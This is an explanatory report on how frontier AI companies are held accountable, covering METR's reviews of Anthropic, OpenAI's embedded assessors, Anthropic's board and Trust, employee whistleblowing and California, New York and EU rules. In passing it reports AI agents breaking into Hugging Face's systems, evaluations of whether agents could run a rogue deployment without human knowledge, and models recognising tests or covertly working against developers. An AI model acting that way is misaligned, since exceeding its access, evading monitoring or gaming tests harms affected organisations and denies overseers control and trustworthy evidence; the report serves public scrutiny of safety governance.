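Reviewers' access did not improve steadily. In October 2026 Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of the August report using only the report's internal version. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback. Still, a reviewer who sees only the company's own account is unlikely to discover a failure that the company missed, which is why adding such a reviewer reduced the chance of a hidden breach so little in the earlier calculation.

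### The exercise with four companies

METR has also tried assessing companies without starting from their reports. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in February and March 2026, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

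The companies METR assessed had no right to approve its public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn, without the public being told, before approving the use of its information. Under such terms, the public can't tell whether a report covers all the companies that volunteered or only those that liked the results.

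METR acknowledged that, because it needed good relations with the companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It wrote that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

### The November 2026 assessment

METR's next investigation examined a single company, Anthropic, in much more depth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

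METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

This work also let METR compare the public and private versions of the August risk report, whose differences Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic described a large speedup from AI, but less than a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

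Anthropic's public statement was not false, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was a poor guide to how close the company was to the doubling set as its AI research threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Someone with only the public report could not have had this argument, which makes it the clearest case so far of what a reviewer with access can add.

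Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The second reason has merit, because faster progress is the danger METR was measuring. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's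 word instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, because METR has less reason to play down the risk, though a second expert with the same access would be better still.

### New terms at Anthropic

On 15 October, three weeks before METR published, Anthropic announced better terms for future work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may also say whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

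Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-level system in which groups at the lowest level, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Groups at the middle level see more and can publish without permission.

McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from this arrangement. In November, Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models, which the reported categories don't obviously cover. METR's first report under the new terms should therefore show how much those terms have changed.

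### When Anthropic's policy requires a review

These arrangements exist because Anthropic agreed to them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also contains rules on external review, with two triggers:

- A review is mandatory if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model *and* Anthropic has "significantly redacted" the public version.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a public or private review of all or part of a report.

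A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI research threshold. A report counts as significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agreed with its conclusions. Anthropic had not declared that any model crossed the threshold when METR did the reviews above, so the first trigger did not require any of them.

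The standards for reviewers are fairly strict. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic should avoid teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on it and similar companies. That last test is easy to pass, because a group could get most of its income from these companies and still qualify.

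Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions Anthropic needs for legal reasons. They comment on the reasons Anthropic gives for redacting the public version, on whether it balances the company's interests fairly against the public's, and on whether any redaction matters to their disagreements. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

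The policy is weaker on timing, because a review can currently arrive after Anthropic has made its decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. It says it may later require the review to come first. The policy also doesn't oblige Anthropic to answer the reviewers' criticisms.

Under a separate rule, which comes closer to verification, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments, such as publishing reports on time. The policy gives the reviewer a known standard, but the review does not examine whether the company's safety judgements were right.

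### Whether the November determination triggers a review

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the AI research threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about the company's direction and the system card is about one model.

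There is a reasonable case that Anthropic must now commission an external review of its next Risk Report, due by February 2027. The policy describes the threshold as reflecting the definition of highly capable models, and lists external review among the things Anthropic will do at that threshold. It also lets Anthropic meet the threshold through expectation alone, and that early warning would have little point if it changed nothing.

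But the wording favours the opposite answer. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its list of plans summarises commitments made elsewhere and adds none. The review rule itself applies to models covered by a Risk Report, and Anthropic says the current model it assessed has not crossed the threshold. Elsewhere, the policy refers explicitly to future models. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead applies if the company "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, but the review rule has no such phrase. On this reading, the obligation begins only when a report covers a model that Anthropic itself judges to have crossed the threshold.

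Anthropic decides which reading is right. The policy gives judgement calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies this officer as McCandlish, the executive who defended the November redactions. The Trust can declare a report significantly redacted, but it cannot declare a model highly capable. The Trust could avoid the dispute over interpretation by requesting a review, though the policy does not specify who decides whether that review is public.

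Outsiders can disagree but have no one to appeal to. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that METR's findings showed the threshold had already been crossed. She works at METR but was giving her own view, and she had not seen the unredacted assessment. Anthropic says it is still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies, and it may well invite a review whatever it concludes. The immediate stakes are modest because METR is already inside the company, but they would be higher if Anthropic ended that arrangement, since the mandatory rule would then matter most.

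### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI announced the first agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
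| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will publish some findings |

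Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessment teams and choose which staff the teams speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the restrictions the article cites come largely from announcements by the parties to the assessment.

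Apollo Research has negotiated some useful protection. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence, but cannot request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

The rule on interviews is more troubling. If an employee told Apollo that a team had skipped a safety check, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what its staff can reveal, and staff are the most likely to know where to look for problems.

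### What a proper audit would require

The terms of these arrangements differ, so two "independent" reviews may justify very different levels of confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common scale. It defines an audit as one in which a third party with deep access to non-public information rigorously verifies a company's safety and security claims and evaluates its practices against relevant standards.

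The scale has four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which the paper describes as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. At level 2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

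METR's November assessment had the access expected at level 2, but it covered only one question, so it probably falls between the first two levels.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. A separate body would accredit auditors and could revoke their accreditation. An audit would expire when its assumptions no longer held, for example because the company had released a new model. Some of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could gain work from such a system, but these safeguards would restrict auditors as well as companies.

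### Why better terms may not be enough

Outside review teams are tiny compared with the companies they examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Even with the same access as employees, three people would not have had time to read all the material.

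Even with better contracts, reviewers would still depend on companies for access, because a company that cannot veto this year's report can still decline to invite the reviewer back. METR doesn't need the fee, but it does need access, and its account of the four-company pilot shows that this need has already affected its choices. A law that guaranteed access would help more than another promise not to interfere.

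Reviewers can also verify a claim only if evidence can settle it, and the science often isn't advanced enough for that. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" promises more than the research can support. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a model may have learned in training to do well on the available tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

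Models that recognise tests are a particular problem because an outside tester may see the same good behaviour as the company did. METR's March review therefore treated the alignment results as weaker evidence and looked for support elsewhere, including in the model's behaviour since its release. This approach is sensible for a model of limited ability, but waiting to see how a more capable model behaves after release is dangerous.

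Outsiders can still verify simpler claims now. Checking whether a company finished its tests before a release, or whether its safety filters were running on every platform, requires records and patience but no new science. An auditor who had sampled Anthropic's contractor platforms in 2025 might have found the missing filters months before the company did.

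## Boards, trusts and employees as judges of the company

Outside reviewers need a company's permission to see its records. Directors and employees see many of those records through their work, and may learn of a problem while there is still time to hold back a release. Bovens allows a forum to be a body inside an organisation, so directors and employees could in principle judge the company. An assessor still has to check whether they are competent and independent, and whether they have a right to ask questions and a duty to judge. The Dutch agency boards that Bovens and colleagues studied had strong rights to ask questions but hardly ever used them.

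### Who decides at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's experts draft each Risk Report and collect criticism of it from other staff. Both go to chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust then receive the report, the criticism and the decision. They can object, but the policy doesn't require them to reach a view.

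The Responsible Scaling Officer has several jobs that an independent system would separate. The officer approves releases, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, and is one of the people who may receive staff complaints that the company has broken it.

The board and the Trust have a veto, and a duty to judge, only when competitors' risks play a "major role" in a decision to go ahead. But the policy doesn't give either of them the power to decide whether the role was major. That looks like a question of interpretation, which would fall to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

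### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust has five trustees, who choose their own successors. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of its management and investors, with no equity in the company. This makes them more financially independent than almost anyone else who sees the full reports.

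Their competence to judge AI safety is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to make up for this by requesting an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The public may never learn whether the Trust has used this power, because the policy allows private reviews and does not require anyone to announce a request.

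The Trust's main power is over the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the Trust has general authority to elect and remove a majority of directors, though one of those seats comes with a condition. The table compares the board as described in early October in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), with the board as described in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, published just before the November share sale.

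| Who fills the seat | Early October 2026 | Under the share-sale structure |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust alone | 4, one of them vacant | 3 |
| The Trust, if the board's nominating committee consents | 0 | 1 |
| Shareholders | 3 | 3, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes |

The founders will probably control the nominating committee, so they could block the Trust's candidate for the seat that would decide a split vote, and later prevent the Trust from removing the director who holds it. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent. But KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because of the Trust's power over the board, and that it used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

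The Trust may have had less power before the sale than the table suggests. loops notes that the Trust was party to a voting agreement that Anthropic had not published, which might have limited the Trust's choices. The Trust had also left one of its four seats empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie.

If the trustees read a Risk Report and concluded that a release broke the policy, they could not order Anthropic to withdraw the model. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they could not dismiss Dario Amodei directly either. They could press the directors to act, and they could replace the three directors whom they alone control, but they would still need a fourth vote. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the reporters that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".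 Even if they succeeded, the model might already have been in use for months.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' returns against the company's stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. This gives some legal protection to directors who vote to delay a profitable model for safety reasons, but it also leaves the board wide discretion to decide that releasing the model serves the mission.

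Two provisions could shift the balance between the Trust and the founders in opposite directions. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The founders' special share can lapse if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. Libnanews' *Anthropic* describes a further 450 days before the company takes the share back. The Trust would keep its appointment rights, but the founders would lose their guaranteed majority in votes for the other directors.

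The board also has a safety and risk committee. When Anthropic filed for the sale, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the Trust fills, so neither owes his place to the founders. Narasimhan's experience in an industry where regulators decide whether a product is safe enough to sell may be useful, but neither man is an AI researcher.

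### OpenAI and the other developers

Under the terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and even halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. The committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that appoints the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider OpenAI's mission and disregard shareholders' returns.

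| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI's committee, as agreed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to ask | Receives Risk Reports and regular briefings | Oversees safety and security practices |
| Competence | Mostly from outside AI, but can call in reviewers | Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning |
| Independence | Trustees have no equity and no board seats | Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board |
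| Power over a release | A veto only when competitors' risks play a major role | Can halt it |
| Public verdict | Not required | Proceedings are confidential |

On paper, OpenAI's committee has more power to judge the company, while Anthropic's Trust is more separate from the company it oversees. Neither has to publish its conclusions. In a 2025 interview, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, would not say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release.

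OpenAI's history also suggests that formal powers can fail even when a board uses them. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, after he had allegedly misled its members. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts how 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return and the board's resignation. Altman came back within days. The board had imposed the heaviest penalty available, but the company could not function without the staff who opposed the decision. The directors had barely explained their reasons, which made it hard for staff or anyone else to support them.

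The other large developers relied on executives in the frameworks they published in 2025. Google DeepMind's framework named internal councils that could review the company's response when a model reached a threshold. Meta's framework left approval to a leadership team, and xAI planned to make specific employees responsible for specific risks. These arrangements can improve decisions, but executives who judge their own company's release are not independent of it. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, also controls most of its shareholder votes, so its board would struggle to overrule him.

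### What employees can see and report

Employees can bring facts to a forum, and they can also act as one by questioning managers and threatening to leave. Both roles depend on what they know. Anthropic promises to share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Until July 2026, all staff with that clearance were entitled to the unredacted version. Anthropic said it made the change because some information is too sensitive to circulate in a growing company.

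Two hundred readers still far outnumber any outside review team to date. They can compare the full report with the public one and object if it misleads, but only the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can declare a report significantly redacted.

Staff who think Anthropic has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy can report it anonymously. They have a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a board member must be among the recipients if the complaint is about that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter, even on complaints it rejects. If it finds a complaint justified and the complaint involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board and "may" tell the public.

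Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising a company, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. This protection matters because staff can have a financial reason to stay silent. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he said he had given up equity to remain free to criticise it. But a duty of confidentiality can have much the same effect, because a former employee who is free to call a company reckless may still be unable to publish the test results that would persuade others.

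### What the law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

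Because SB 53 requires the developers it covers to follow their published frameworks, an employee who reports a breach of the framework can be protected. An employee who reports a broken promise that appears only in a voluntary policy may not be. SB 53 also doesn't include journalists or evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected reports.

Since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected its employees if they report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. That could include a false statement to investors about safety, but not a dangerous decision that the company described honestly. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers who report security vulnerabilities and dangers as well as violations of law.

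### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

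Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve that ability. He said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied it, and according to the researchers' letter, quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warned that colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

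OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, they said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also said that the breach went beyond what the letter described and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They declined to give details because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

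The two accounts may be less contradictory than they sound. A researcher can raise an important concern and also share something he shouldn't, and a company can enforce a real rule more readily against people who annoy it. Outsiders cannot tell what happened in this case. OpenAI may be right to keep personnel records private, but it investigated the case, imposed the penalty and published the only findings, so its denial is another self-report.

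The reason for the dismissals could matter legally too. If OpenAI punished Korbak for warning his managers about a catastrophic danger, SB 53 might protect him. If it punished him for what he told METR, the law's whistleblower protection probably wouldn't apply, even though METR was there to investigate a safety failure.

The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee, among others. The committee is a natural forum for such a dispute. It could read the investigation file and publish a short finding on whether the stated reason for the dismissals was genuine, without revealing what the researchers had shared. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a limited agreement with METR in November.

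### The resignations

An employee who resigns can speak more freely than one who stays. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with human lives. His posts drew more than 123 million views in a day, according to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter hostile to him. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed the warning. About a month later David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

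Amuse on X objects that Coxon produced no document or hidden incident, only a forecast of what competition might make companies do. When WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." This is a fair reason not to treat his resignation as evidence of a broken promise. If anything, the answer is evidence in Anthropic's favour, since he had just denounced the company in public and had little reason to flatter it. His warning is still worth hearing because he saw the pressure firsthand, but other people can't check a forecast the way they could check a missing test.

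### How much an insider's judgement is worth

Insiders are arguably the best-informed judges of the company. They know which tests a team skipped and hear the arguments before a release, while an outside reviewer with six days on site may not know which questions to ask. Insiders can also act early, when fixing a problem means days of delay rather than a recall.

Most employees know little beyond their own area. Anthropic's safety filters were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months before the company closed the gap, so having many employees did not guarantee that anyone would notice. Employees also depend on the company for their pay and often own shares that could lose value after a damaging disclosure. Those who lose confidence in the company tend to leave, and their knowledge then goes out of date. Approval among the remaining staff may be high partly because the critics have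 left.

Directors and trustees can be better protected from these pressures, but they rely heavily on what executives choose to tell them. Employees can supply the facts that executives leave out if they have a safe way to reach the board or the Trust, either of which can then use its formal powers to demand an answer.

This oversight contributes to public accountability only if some of its results are published. Anthropic already prepares quarterly updates for its board on reports of non-compliance, so it could publish how many reports it received and how many it upheld, with a general description of each serious case. The Trust could state briefly in an attachment to every Risk Report whether it agrees with the conclusion and whether any trustee dissented. Readers would still have to rely on the trustees' assessment of the evidence, but they would know what people with no equity in the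 company had concluded.

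## Watchdogs, public institutes and regulators as judges of the company

A statement from Anthropic's trustees would still come from within the company's structure. Outsiders are freer to reach an unwelcome verdict, but many can't make the company answer questions. The table ranks outside bodies by what they can compel, weakest first, and shows how each fares on the other tests for a forum.

| Forum | What it can compel | Competence | Independence | Duty to judge |
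|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists and watchdog groups | Nothing | Varies, but some specialise in safety policies | Good | None, though many publish verdicts |
| Public testing institutes | Nothing | High for testing models | Weakened by their need for access | None |
| Legislators | Testimony and documents, if a committee issues a subpoena | Usually limited | Good, apart from party politics | None |
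| State offices that receive safety reports | The reports listed in the law | New to AI | Good | Must review companies' incident reports |
| State attorneys general | Evidence, once they investigate | Strong on law, weaker on AI | Good | None |
| EU AI Office | Documents, answers and access to models | Specialist staff | Good | None |

### Forums with no right to an answer

Watchdogs and journalists raised the disputes over xAI, OpenAI and Google described earlier, mostly by comparing a company's promise with something else the company had published. This method works only if both are public. The Midas Project had to ask Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for Deep Think, and Google was free to ignore the question.

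Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has forbidden large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their safety frameworks. The ban isn't limited to official filings, so a developer that misleads a watchdog in a reply could face a penalty, though no rule requires it to reply.

The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can run tests that few watchdogs can. But they get access to unreleased models only if the companies agree.

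*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company could disclose before it trains a model, including the expected dates, the computing power, the model's predicted abilities, and which evaluators will test it and for how many weeks. A government could check these figures against each other, because computing power and data give a rough idea of what a model will be able to do. It could also ask afterwards whether the company had done what it said. Belfield points out that companies already hold this information, so the burden would be small, but they would still have to agree to share it.

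Testing institutes also judge models rather than whether companies keep their promises. The US center's results for GPT-5.3-Codex were relevant to whether OpenAI had followed its framework, but the center had no duty to rule on that question.

An individual legislator has little more power than a journalist to make a company answer. When Congressman Greg Casar thought Anthropic had not addressed his question about its test environments, he could only write again. A congressional committee can subpoena witnesses and documents, and a public hearing would come close to what Steffek means by public accountability. But a majority of the committee usually has to support holding a hearing, and the committee doesn't have to decide whether the company kept a particular promise.

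### What California, New York and the EU require

Regulators have more power, and three sets of rules now give legal weight to safety frameworks. The first is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025). The second is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which lawmakers replaced almost entirely with a text introduced in the New York State Senate (2026). The third is the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary and sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the chapter for staff at AI companies.

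| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: code of practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | The same, but the framework must go into detail | A summary of the framework where needed to assess or reduce risk; the AI Office gets the full text |
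| Changes to the framework | New text and a justification within 30 days | The same | A log of what changed and why |
| Incidents to report | Death or injury from weight theft or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer by a model | The same | Serious disruption of infrastructure, cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
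| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Who enforces | Attorney General only | Attorney General; the new office for failures to register | European Commission, through the AI Office |
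| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Independent check of compliance | None | None | Outsiders test most new models, but need not check whether the company followed its framework |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

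Under both state laws, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of models that the company uses only internally. In California, the company need only describe how it "approaches" each subject. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the law "does not prescribe any particular standards". For example, a company could describe its approach to outside assessment by promising to use assessors whenever it thought they would help.

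New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects. Its Attorney General could therefore argue that a vague framework violates the law, but a detailed description of weak safeguards would probably comply.

The rule on changes to frameworks is weak in both states. A company can relax its framework, release a model and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. The reasons don't have to be good, and nobody has the power to reject them. For example, xAI risked a penalty under SB 53 for releasing a model that exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty, until it removed that limit.

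The states' definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, neither law would require the company to report the theft as one. A signatory to the EU code would have five days to report it. The missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms probably wouldn't qualify under the state laws either, since the company found no clear misuse.

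New York is stricter than California about when the reporting period begins. California gives a company 15 days from when it discovers an incident, while New York gives it 72 hours, which can begin as soon as the company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Under New York's rule, a company therefore can't postpone its report by prolonging its investigation.

Under the EU code, a signatory must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks after its first report until it has resolved the incident. It then has 60 days to file a final report that covers the root cause and what it did to correct the problem.

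### What the public and the regulators can see

Much of this information is never published, so reporting it makes companies accountable to a state agency but hardly to the public. Incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use are exempt from public records laws in both states. California's emergency office must publish an annual report, but with the incidents anonymised and combined. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first one. Since the law covers only a few large developers, the office may have to leave out most details to keep them anonymous.

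Both laws do improve on how companies handle redactions on their own. A developer may remove material from a published document only for listed reasons, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the full version for five years. But neither state has an official whose routine job is to read that version, so an unjustified redaction would probably be discovered only in an investigation.

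The ban on false statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption may well protect a company that gives false reassurance about a gap it hasn't found yet, as Anthropic did in its February 2026 risk report. The exemption is fair to honest companies, but it also means the law does little about breaches a company fails to notice.

The EU AI Office has the strongest right to demand information. The AI Act lets the Commission require documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Companies that have trained a model above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations have to comply with the Act even if they don't sign the code. Meta, which declined to sign, has to find another way to show that it complies, and Kodama and Chen note that companies that don't sign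 may receive more requests for information and access.

The code also has firmer rules on outside testing than either state law. Signatories should have independent evaluators test each new frontier model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The code recommends giving evaluation teams at least twenty business days with a model before release. An evaluator under these rules might find that a model is dangerous but never learn that the company had skipped one of its own tests.

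### The position in December 2026

Only California's law and the EU's rules are fully in force. The Commission has had its enforcement powers over general-purpose models for just four months. California's SB 53 doesn't require the Attorney General to investigate a complaint, such as the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, or to explain a decision not to act. Nobody else can sue for the civil penalty.

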